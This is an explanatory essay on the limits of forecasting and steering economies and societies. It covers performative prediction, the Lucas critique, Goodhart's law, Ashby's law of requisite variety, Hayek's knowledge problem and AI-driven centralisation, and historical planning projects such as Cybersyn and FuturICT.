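The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and therefore the outcome. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end.

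In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices, and Herbert Simon replied with a study of elections, where a poll can win votes for the leader or the underdog. All three accepted that a public forecast can change the outcome. But they showed that at least one forecast will still come true if the outcome has upper and lower limits and varies continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

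Suppose a city forecasts how full its rush-hour trains will be, as a percentage of capacity, and some travellers stay at home when they expect a crowd. Suppose also that if the city forecasts *P*%, the trains will be (60 − 0.5*P*)% full. A forecast of 60% leaves them 30% full and a forecast of 30% leaves them 45% full, so both are wrong. A forecast of 40% is correct, because the trains are then 40% full.

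If crowding changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the crowding it produces. Trains can't be emptier than a forecast of 0 or fuller than a forecast of 100. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, crowding starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Because crowding doesn't jump, the two must be equal somewhere along the way.

Now suppose people switch abruptly, so that the trains are 70% full whenever the forecast is below 50% and 30% full otherwise. A forecast of 70% leaves the trains 30% full, and a forecast of 30% leaves them 70% full. No other forecast can be correct, because the trains are always either 70% or 30% full. The city therefore cannot publish a correct forecast, even if it knows exactly how people will react.

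*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think the 1954 result hardly ever applies, because social reactions are rarely continuous. This seems too pessimistic for a crowd. If one traveller stays at home when the forecast reaches 45 and another when it reaches 52, the total changes gradually even though each person switches abruptly. The objection is stronger when a single government reacts, since it either closes the schools or keeps them open.

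A bigger difficulty is that the forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the correct forecast depends on how much people believe it. If travellers react half as strongly as the city assumes, crowding is 60 − 0.25*P* and the correct forecast is 48. If the city publishes 40, its trains will be 50% full. Jordan (1980) identified another obstacle in *On the predictability of economic events*. A statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

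Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as in traffic, from people who copy what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. A forecast of a bank run can come true solely because everyone believes it. An election forecast can either help bring about the predicted result or make it less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that an apparently certain victory can keep the candidate's supporters at home or mobilise the other side.

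### Forecasting each policy separately

A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead a government to order social distancing, which stops the rise. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simple version in which no forecast can be correct. The government orders distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to no outbreak, and any forecast of 50% or lower leads to one.

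The solution is to publish a forecast for each policy, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts hold whichever policy the government chooses. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures under several pollution scenarios, and so does anyone who uses a simulator to compare a reform with current law.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the policy. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home, there may be few cases even without distancing rules. Boeken and colleagues prove that without this condition a correct forecast may not exist. The ministry can also check the forecast only for the policy it chose.

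Paying forecasters for accuracy can also give them a reason to distort their forecasts. Suppose a contractor is sure that a strict lockdown would leave few cases but can't tell what a mild one would do. If paid for accuracy, the contractor has a reason to exaggerate the danger of the mild lockdown so that ministers choose the strict one, whose outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues show that standard scoring rules do not generally prevent such distortions. One remedy, under certain conditions, is to reward the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out.

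Public forecasts can also change what officials tell each other. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) is a theoretical paper about a treasury that sets the budget of an agency with better local knowledge, while an independent council forecasts the economy. The agency wants more money than the treasury wants to give, especially when the outlook is good. A forecast that widens this gap can make the agency's advice less informative, so the most precise forecast isn't always the best one to publish.

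### The Lucas critique

A forecast can fail even if the ministry never publishes it, because a new policy may lead people to behave differently from how they did in the simulator's data. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*.

One of Lucas's examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which economists call the Phillips curve. Here is a simplified version, with everything in percentages:

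*extra output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)*

In Lucas's model, a seller who sees her own price rise can't tell whether her goods have become more popular or all prices are rising. When inflation is higher than expected, sellers mistake some of it for extra demand and produce more.

Suppose people have long expected 2% inflation, and in past records output is half a percent higher for each extra point of inflation. A modeller who relies on those records will predict that 10% inflation would raise output by 0.5 × (10 − 2), or 4%. That would be right if the inflation came as a surprise. But if the government keeps inflation at 10%, people come to expect it, and the gain falls to 0.5 × (10 − 10), or zero.

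The 0.5 can change too, because in Lucas's model it depends on how much of the variation in prices comes from demand for particular goods and how much from general inflation. If the two have the same variance, sellers attribute half of an unexpected price rise to demand for their own goods. If erratic policy triples the variance of general inflation, they attribute only a quarter of the rise to that demand, and the same surprise produces half as much extra output.

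Ignoring expectations can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Lucas considered a tax credit for investment that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five. Firms would hurry to invest while it lasted. He calculated that the effect could be about 4.5 times as large as a standard estimate that treated the credit as permanent, though a more realistic model would probably reduce that figure somewhat.

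Lucas did not deny that the models of the time made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies. He concluded that economists can evaluate published and well-understood rules but not unannounced decisions, because they can't estimate how people will respond to a policy those people don't understand. Policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence".

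### Can a model survive a change of policy?

The standard reply to Lucas is to use structural models, which hold people's preferences fixed and calculate how they would behave under the new policy. In the inflation example, a structural model would raise expected inflation from 2% to 10% along with actual inflation. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, an early paper with a similar approach, changed how two existing models of the US economy were simulated so that expectations adjusted to each policy.

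Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, used simulated economies to measure how much training on data from many policies could improve forecasts after a policy change. Xu first used structural models to generate data under one policy, then trained neural networks to predict each period from the one before. The networks did well until the policy changed. In the simplest economy, under a different rule for government spending, their error relative to the normal variation in the data rose from less than 0.1 to between 1.2 and 2.9. When Xu trained the same networks on the same amount of data, this time generated under many policies, their error under the new spending rule fell to between 0.06 and 0.3.

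The networks' errors were much smaller for some policy changes. When a simulated central bank began to react more strongly to inflation, the economy stayed within the range covered by the networks' training data, and their errors stayed below 0.2. A more generous unemployment benefit or a new carbon tax moved the economy outside that range, and the errors were large again.

The structural models were correct by definition in these experiments, because they had generated the data. The new policies also lay within the range that the wider training had covered. Xu therefore shows how useful a correct structural model would be, but not whether anyone has one for a real economy. The historical evidence is also disputed. Some Keynesian economists tested whether policy changes had altered behaviour in the 1970s, and questioned whether such shifts in behaviour explained why inflation and unemployment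 had risen together.

Another reply is that forecasts stay reliable when policy changes are small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that the Lucas critique applies to its method, which relies on responses estimated from past data. But it cites an older argument that some policy changes are so small that the public would take a long time to notice them. This is plausible for a central bank that keeps interest rates a quarter of a point above their usual path for a few months. Lucas had already rejected this argument as a general defence, because some policies change behaviour at once. For example, households that know an income tax surcharge is temporary will immediately start to spend a larger share of their remaining income. A government is also most likely to need a simulator for large reforms, which people will notice.

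### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A policy can also corrupt the data a forecast depends on. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law is now better known in the more general form that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

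The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. Under Campbell's law, pressure on an indicator distorts the activity it measures as well as the figures. One of his examples was school tests, which may be good guides to what pupils know under ordinary teaching but become worse ones when teachers aim for high scores.

In 1996 Chicago began to hold back pupils with low test scores and to put schools with poor results on probation. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test records for classes with suspicious patterns of answers and large gains that vanished the following year. In 2003 they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Even fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated.

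A simulator built on Chicago's earlier scores would have counted these gains as learning. Retraining it on later scores would not have fixed this, because those scores included the falsified answers. The Lucas critique, by contrast, applies even if no one falsifies the data.

### When a model learns from its own effects

When forecasts go wrong, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, but those data partly reflect how people responded to the last forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field of the same name. In one of their examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

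In their terms, a model is stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would not change it. A model is optimal if no other model would have a smaller prediction error when each is tested on the data its own use would produce.

In the train example, the stable forecast is 40. Suppose the city doesn't know how travellers respond, so each day it forecasts the crowding it saw the day before. The table shows what happens with the original response, 60 − 0.5*P*, and with a stronger one, 88 − 1.2*P*, for which the stable forecast is also 40.

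| Day | Forecast (slope −0.5) | Crowding | Forecast (slope −1.2) | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 16 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 16 | 68.8 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 | 68.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 5.4 | 81.5 |
| 5 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 81.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 0 | 88 |

With the weaker response, the forecast's distance from 40 halves each day. With the stronger one, the distance grows by a fifth each day until the trains are empty. After that, the city alternately forecasts empty trains on crowded days and crowded trains on empty days.

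Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

*ε < γ / β*

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The strong convexity *γ* is how sharply the model's loss (the penalty for its errors) curves upwards around the best settings. The smoothness *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. For a single forecast with a squared-error penalty, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1. The sensitivity is 0.5 in the first train example and 1.2 in the second. If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

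The forecast of 40 is correct in both examples, so retraining may fail to find a correct forecast even when one exists. The city could solve this problem by moving its forecast only halfway towards the latest figure each day. With the stronger response, the forecast would then go from 60 to 38 and then to 40.2.

Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can then remain stable even when people react more strongly to the forecast. If the forecast accounts for only half of the effect on the data, a sensitivity of 1.2 counts as 0.6, and retraining no longer diverges. But outside events, such as the opening of a new business district, also move the stable point, so the city has to keep retraining to follow it.

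A ministry would also want to know how uncertain such forecasts are. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, provide a method for calculating confidence intervals when predictions affect outcomes. They believe it is the first such method, which suggests that the margins of error on earlier forecasts of this kind did not account for this effect.

### Why an accurate forecast can be useless

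A stable model can look flawless because the data that result from its use never contradict it, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. Suppose that whenever a regulator forecasts that some percentage of savers will withdraw their money from a bank, another 10% of savers do so too. Retraining raises the forecast until it reaches 100%, at which point the forecast is accurate but the bank has collapsed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can even have the largest prediction error of any model, when each is tested on the data its own use would produce.

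Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasts can always match outcomes on average if the forecaster may choose them partly at random, even when people react abruptly. In the city whose trains are 70% full when the forecast is below 50% and 30% full otherwise, the forecaster could toss a coin each morning and publish 49.9% for heads and 50% for tails. Over a year, the forecasts and the crowding would both average about 50%, but the trains would never be half full. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass this test and a wide range of similar ones while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

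Choosing the forecasts with the smallest error can be harmful in another way. Suppose, to adapt a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues, that an employment agency gives more help to jobseekers with a higher forecast chance of finding work. The share who find work is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast among experienced jobseekers, and 20% plus a fifth of the forecast among inexperienced ones.

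| Group | Stable forecast | Share who find work | Forecast with the smallest error | Share who find work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 75% | 75% | 83% | 77% |
| Inexperienced | 25% | 25% | 17% | 23% |

The stable forecasts are exactly right. The optimal forecasts are wrong for both groups, but their average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 instead of 0.188) because they push each group's result closer to 0% or 100%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. An agency that judged its software by this error alone would give more help to people who needed it less. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" for reducing error by changing outcomes, and "learning" for adapting a model to people as they are.

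### Do LLM agents react to a new policy?

LLM agents don't follow a fixed rule estimated from past behaviour. An agent that reads about a new tax can reconsider its plans, so these agents might seem to escape the Lucas critique. In the tax simulation by Karten and colleagues, the workers' elasticity changed whenever the planner changed the rates, so the planner had to keep recalculating the best tax. The researchers also let the workers vote on who should set taxes, and argue that this mitigates the critique because the rules evolve with the economy. But voting does not make the workers' reactions to a tax more realistic.

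*EconAI* (2026) tested how agents respond to news. From March 2020 in the simulation, it told every agent that the United States had declared a Covid-19 emergency, and changed nothing else. Simulated households saved more as a precaution. Unemployment rose sharply, and through 2021 it stayed higher than in a run without the news. So the agents can change their behaviour without new numerical settings. However, the language model's training data probably included accounts of the 2020 economy, so the model may have reproduced what happened instead of working out a response.

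Research on simulated online communities has a similar weakness. According to *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), it has focused on whether agents behave plausibly and paid less attention to which causal claims a simulated intervention can justify.

Lucas's inflation example suggests a more demanding test. Simulated firms should produce more when 10% inflation surprises them, but not once they expect it. To pass for the right reasons, the agents would have to weigh the future roughly as people do. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that LLM agents give less weight to future rewards than people do and are less averse to losses. Such agents would probably react too little to a pension cut announced twenty years in advance.

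Simulated agents could not use a loophole that the simulator leaves out, even if they weighed the future as people do. A simulator that reduces thousands of pages of tax law to a handful of rates will overestimate the revenue from any tax that people can avoid through the missing loopholes.

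## Can an institution steer a system because it can model it?

A good model helps an institution steer a system, but the institution also needs timely information about the system's current state, enough different ways to influence it, and the authority to use them. This would be true even of a ministry whose simulator accounted for every loophole and every change in expectations. Three ambitious plans to use models to guide an economy or a society, in Chile, Britain and the European Union, all fell short of their supporters' hopes.

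### Measurement, instruments and authority

Correcting an economy using late data can make its swings worse. Suppose an economy, left alone, would run 1% above its normal output in one half-year, 1% below it in the next, and so on. A ministry that offsets each swing as it happens keeps output steady. If its figures arrive six months late, it cuts spending during the slump and raises it during the boom, which doubles each swing to 2%. The ministry can use a simulator to make up for the delay if the swings are regular enough to forecast, but not if they come from wars or bank failures.

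*The Limits of Policy Analytics* (Longo and Dobell, 2018) argues that continuous, data-driven policymaking suits local problems where the effects show quickly and people agree on the aim. Most policies take much longer to show results. Faster data also does little to speed up representative governments, which the paper points out are slow to act because they have to make changes legitimately and answer for them.

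A government also generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets, as the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed in the early 1950s. Suppose a ministry wants to cut unemployment by one percentage point without raising inflation, and each £10 billion of extra spending lowers unemployment by half a point but raises inflation by half a point. If it uses spending alone to reach its unemployment target, inflation rises by one point, however good the forecast. If a £10 billion cut in employers' payroll tax lowers both unemployment and inflation by half a point, the ministry can combine it with £10 billion of spending to reach both targets. This would not work if the tax cut raised inflation as much as the spending did.

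Tinbergen's rule assumes that the government knows what its instruments do. In 1967 the economist William Brainard worked out how far to adjust an instrument with an uncertain effect in order to minimize the average squared miss from the target. When the typical error in the estimated effect is half the size of the effect, the government should make only 80% of the adjustment that the estimate implies. When the error is as large as the effect, it should make half. A ministry with a poor simulator should therefore make smaller adjustments, but it needs to know how large the simulator's errors are to do so.

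An institution also needs the authority to act on its model's results. The university emergency team's simulation supported opening a new stadium exit, but the team needed approval to do so.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asked how far a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes when it has only a few possible responses.

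Suppose an energy shock can raise a household's weekly bill by any whole number of pounds from 1 to 12, and a ministry can pay the household nothing, £1 or £2.

| Rise in the bill | Payment | Household is worse off by |
|---|---|---|
| £1, £2 or £3 | £0, £1 or £2 | £1 |
| £4, £5 or £6 | £0, £1 or £2 | £4 |
| £7, £8 or £9 | £0, £1 or £2 | £7 |
| £10, £11 or £12 | £0, £1 or £2 | £10 |

The ministry has reduced 12 possible outcomes to four, and no plan could leave fewer. For any given payment, each rise leaves the household worse off by a different amount, so an outcome can occur at most once per payment, or three times across the three payments. Twelve disturbances (the rises) and three responses (the payments) therefore leave at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

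The law concerns only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. If the ministry could pay £0, £4 or £8 instead, four outcomes would still remain, but they would be losses of £1, £2, £3 and £4. A simulator could help the ministry find these better payments, but the ministry would need a fourth payment option to reduce the number of outcomes below four.

What the ministry can measure limits it in the same way. If it can tell only whether a rise is above or below £6.50, it can choose between only two responses, and at least six outcomes remain. Ashby described this as a limit on communication, in which a regulator can remove no more disturbance than the information it receives and passes on.

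Governments can increase their variety by paying each household a different amount, and software makes this much cheaper. But an official cannot check a formula that produces a million payments as quickly as a table of three. An institution may therefore gain control over outcomes but understand less about how it achieves them.

Ashby's minimum falls when the system absorbs some disturbances by itself. For example, if household savings gave each pair of neighbouring shocks the same effect, three responses could reduce 12 disturbances to two outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference article, describes a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. These two actions normally let it find food and escape poisons in quite a complex environment.

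Ashby applied the law to a whole country when he wrote that Adolf Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", since one person can select only so many responses. But he also stressed that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is a fact about how entries in a table can be arranged. Nobody can write out such a table for a country, so the law cannot show how much control a particular government has.

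### What the "good regulator" theorem proves

A later theorem seems to show that steering requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory".

Conant and Ashby define the best regulator as the one that makes outcomes most predictable. Suppose a regulator responds to the same event with either of two actions, and these lead to different outcomes. It is not the best regulator, because it could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, using both is an unnecessary complication. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed action for each event, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

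This is such a weak sense of "model" that the energy ministry's list of payments would qualify, even if nobody there knew why bills rise. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He also notes that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the result concerns how a regulator behaves, not what is inside it.

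Several stronger results exist, each with its own conditions:

- Wentworth proves that a regulator must store a real model, in the form of probabilities for the system's possible states, if it has to keep information for later, storage is costly, and it may face many different decisions. A statistics office that collects data before anyone knows which policies ministers will consider is in roughly this position.
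- Engineers have the internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), it requires a controller that perfectly cancels a certain kind of disturbance to contain a copy of the process that generates it. To cancel a seasonal swing exactly, for instance, the controller needs something inside it that swings with the seasons.
- Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. They accept that these beliefs may be trivial.

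In all of these results, successful regulation is the premise and the conclusion is about a model. A government that has bought a simulator needs the reverse, that a good model leads to successful regulation, and none of the theorems supports that. For example, a ministry with a perfect model of energy bills could not steer them if it had only one possible payment to make.

### A 2026 account of losing control

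*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) uses Ashby's ideas to explain how people and institutions might lose control as AI spreads. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. An institution in control can revise its goals and runs a continuous loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It has enough variety in its responses to deal with disturbances, and its departments do not work against one another.

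Chin and colleagues distinguish the number of things a system could do, which they call intrinsic variety, from the number it will do, which they call effective variety. A benefits agency might have the legal power to set every payment individually, but if its software offers three standard rates, in practice it can choose only among those three.

Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Even without very capable AI, a court that receives a flood of AI-generated fake evidence faces more disturbances than before, and an office whose staff have let their skills fade has fewer ways to respond. Some sociologists think that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who can observe a system and reliably nudge it towards a goal has control in the sense that matters.

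The framework is a useful checklist because it covers broken sensors and missing powers as well as faulty forecasts. But it provides no way to measure an institution's variety, so it can't be used to establish whether a particular government has enough. Its claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of whatever it is trying to influence also rests on an uncritical reading of Conant and Ashby's theorem.

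### Hayek's knowledge problem

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" gives a different reason a model might not be enough. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could have that information.

The relevant facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about a particular place and moment, such as which ship is about to sail half-empty. Hayek wrote that such knowledge by its nature "cannot enter into statistics". Some of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot easily put it into words. This knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because the economic problem is mainly one of adapting to change.

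Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek's argument applies much more to some policies than to others. A ministry that simulates a benefit change needs data on household incomes and the text of the rules, which it largely has. To decide how much tin each factory should receive, it would need the knowledge that Hayek thought it could never get.

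### Could AI bring that knowledge to the centre?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both halves of this case. It can turn local know-how into data by learning from sales records, sensors and transcripts of experts at work. It can also process far more data than any head office could. They predict that decision rights (the authority to make particular decisions) will therefore move towards the centre.

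One example is a café chain with two managers and a headquarters. The managers put effort into learning neighbourhood tastes. No contract can specify this effort in advance, and everyone bargains over the proceeds later. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if the bargaining failed, so she keeps more of what her effort earns and has more reason to make that effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort more productive.

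When only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the model always favours letting her own the café. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek. When headquarters can own the knowledge too, central ownership is certain to produce more if

*λ > 1 + 3α*

Here *λ* is the factor by which coordination raises the return on effort, and *α* is the return a manager could get alone, as a share of the return from working with headquarters without coordination. If *α* is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the return by more than 60%.

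A larger chain also has to process information from every café. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle *K*, the condition becomes

*λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))*

With 100 cafés, an *α* of 0.2 and a coordination gain of 50%, headquarters must be able to handle at least 81 cafés before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. AI raises *K*, so more organisations meet the formula's condition.

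The early evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had taken decision-making out of the stores. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger.

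The two company cases show decisions moving to the centre, but the market-share figures do not. Large chains can gain sales because they buy more cheaply, whether or not their store managers have any discretion. Most of these changes also came before modern AI. And Walmart plans inside a market, where it can see what its suppliers and rivals charge and loses customers if it plans badly. A government planning a whole economy would lack both those prices and that check on its mistakes.

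### Goldfarb's and Acemoglu's objections

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well decentralize control. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the tacit knowledge, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI makes that knowledge easy to copy, a café owner may no longer need the head office. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly and cheaply, as personal computers and the internet did.

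Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their reasoning can support this conclusion, but think the gains from coordination will usually outweigh this effect. Both sides cite a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that one person could run a billion-dollar company. Such a company would concentrate its decisions in one person, but that person could compete with firms that employ thousands. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of decision rights within a firm can support broad conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

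In a June 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu objected to AI central planning partly because Hayek was concerned with how people create information as well as how they use it. The café model leaves out a related problem. Once headquarters has copied what a manager knows about her neighbourhood, she has less reason to keep learning about it, so the copy goes out of date. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect people to have less incentive to invest in their skills.

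Acemoglu's other objection is that planners can have good information and use it to do terrible harm. About five million Ukrainians starved in the early 1930s because Stalin used what he knew about the harvest to take as much grain as possible, not because he miscalculated. Both objections would hold even if AI were good at calculation.

Acemoglu thinks that protecting decentralisation may now require more regulation, because a few companies may come to control much of the world's information through their AI models. People usually use Hayek's ideas to argue for less regulation.

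### Kydland and Prescott against optimal control

Optimal control is a branch of mathematics for finding the best sequence of actions over time, such as when to fire a rocket's engines. In 1973 the magazine *Business Week* suggested that optimal control might soon give economists a "mathematical supertool" that would prescribe the timing and dose of every policy. Longo and Dobell recount that a Canadian minister, C. M. Drury, replied two years later that he was not yet ready to replace his traditional public servants with it.

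In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that optimal control is the wrong tool for economic policy, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later. Unlike the Lucas critique, their argument applies even if the government's model is perfect.

One of their examples is building on a flood plain. Suppose a developer can save £2 million by building there, floods would then do £8 million of damage to the homes, and a dam to prevent this would cost taxpayers £5 million. The best outcome is that nobody builds. The government therefore announces that it will never pay for a dam, and a developer who believed this would stay away. But once the homes are standing, it is worth spending £5 million on a dam to prevent £8 million of damage. The developer can work this out in advance, so it builds the homes, the government builds the dam, and society is £3 million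 worse off. A government that used a perfect simulator to find the best policy at that point would choose the dam.

The same problem arises with inflation. A government that has promised stable prices can gain some extra output by surprising people with higher inflation. But people see the temptation and expect the inflation, so the country gets higher prices and no extra output.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should choose simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and should make those rules slow to change. They suggested a two-year delay before new rules took effect. O'Reilly proposed almost the opposite, that agencies constantly revise their regulations in response to new data.

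Economists have made several replies. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that a government may keep its promises without a binding rule if breaking them would make the public trust it less in later years. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that the central bankers he knew were not trying to gain output through surprise inflation. Rules can also do harm. For example, a ban on dams would be a disaster for an old town that a changing river had begun to threaten.

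Control theorists adapted their methods as well. They can now calculate the best plan for a government that can commit to one, or the best plan that people would believe from a government that can't. In 2012 Janet Yellen, then vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, used optimal control calculations in speeches about how long to keep interest rates low. Optimal control survived as an aid to committees that still set policy themselves.

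### Cybersyn, 1971 to 1973

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile was nationalising industry and needed a way to manage it. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited Stafford Beer to help, which led to Project Cybersyn. Beer was a British management consultant who had built his theory of organisations on Ashby's law.

Chile's Project Cybersyn had four parts. A network of telex machines carried production figures from factories to Santiago, where statistical software checked them for unusual changes. An economic simulator called CHECO was supposed to let officials try out policies. The best-known part was a futuristic operations room with seven swivel chairs, where managers would discuss what the screens showed.

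Beer wanted to limit how much headquarters decided, so when the software found a problem, the factory was to have some time to solve it before the alert went to the next level up. In Ashby's terms, this left most of the variety with the people closest to the disturbances, which also partly answers Hayek's objection.

The telex network, which contained no model, was the part of the system that proved useful. When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, officials used it to find out where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. The simulator never developed far enough to guide policy, and the operations room remained a prototype. According to the historian Eden Medina, the system had reached about a quarter of the nationalised firms by May 1973, at least to some degree. Medina also describes a cement works whose manager had already dealt with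 a coal shortage when the official warning arrived, several days late.

Cybersyn ended because the military overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. It was never fully tested, so we don't know whether the design would have worked. But better production figures would not have solved Chile's main problems, which included very high inflation, a shortage of foreign currency and a bitter conflict over whether the country should be socialist.

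### Britain's Committee on Policy Optimisation

Britain considered optimal control more cautiously. Jeremy Bray, a Labour MP who had worked in industry as a mathematician, wanted the Treasury to use it. He also helped pass a 1975 law that made the Treasury publish its forecasts and open its economic model to outsiders. The government then appointed a committee under the economist James Ball to assess whether optimal control could help set economic policy.

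The committee reported in 1978 and built no system of its own. It thought the Treasury should develop the technique, but it did not recommend letting the calculation set policy. It favoured the technique largely because calculating a model's "best" policy is a good way to expose the model's oddities and to make ministers' trade-offs explicit. If the result includes an absurd tax rate, the cause is usually a faulty equation, which officials might not have noticed when using the model only for forecasts.

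The report was soon out of date, because Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, rejected fine-tuning the economy. In 1980 it announced targets for the growth of the money supply several years ahead, which were closer to the kind of rule that Kydland and Prescott had in mind. In the first year the money supply grew far faster than the target range allowed, so steering the economy by a published rule proved no easier than fine-tuning it.

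### FuturICT and Dirk Helbing

FuturICT (2012), the most ambitious of the three plans, never got beyond a pilot phase. The proposal named Steven Bishop of University College London as coordinator and Dirk Helbing, a physicist in Zurich known for models of traffic and crowds, as scientific coordinator. They planned a "Planetary Nervous System" to gather data from phones, social media and public infrastructure. A "Living Earth Simulator" would use these data to explore "what if" questions about health, finance, cities and energy. A third platform would open the data and models to everyone.

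FuturICT competed for one of two European research grants worth up to €1 billion each over ten years. It had about 2,000 supporters and offers of more than €90 million in matching support. In January 2013 the European Commission chose projects on the material graphene and on simulating the human brain instead. The simulator was never built because FuturICT lost that competition, which did not test whether the simulator could have worked.

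Helbing later became a prominent critic of steering society with data. In 2015 he and eight co-authors published a manifesto in a German science magazine that warned that governments and companies were moving from programming computers to programming people. In his Edge essay *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, he attacked the "magic formula" that more data brings more knowledge, more power and more success.

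In the essay, Helbing argues that optimising a society would require an agreed goal and a world that is simple, predictable and slow to change. None of these conditions holds. People disagree about whether to maximise income, sustainability, lifespan or happiness. He also claims, without offering measurements, that as the world becomes more connected, its complexity grows faster than the available data and computing power. This would mean that a central regulator falls further and further short of the variety it needs.

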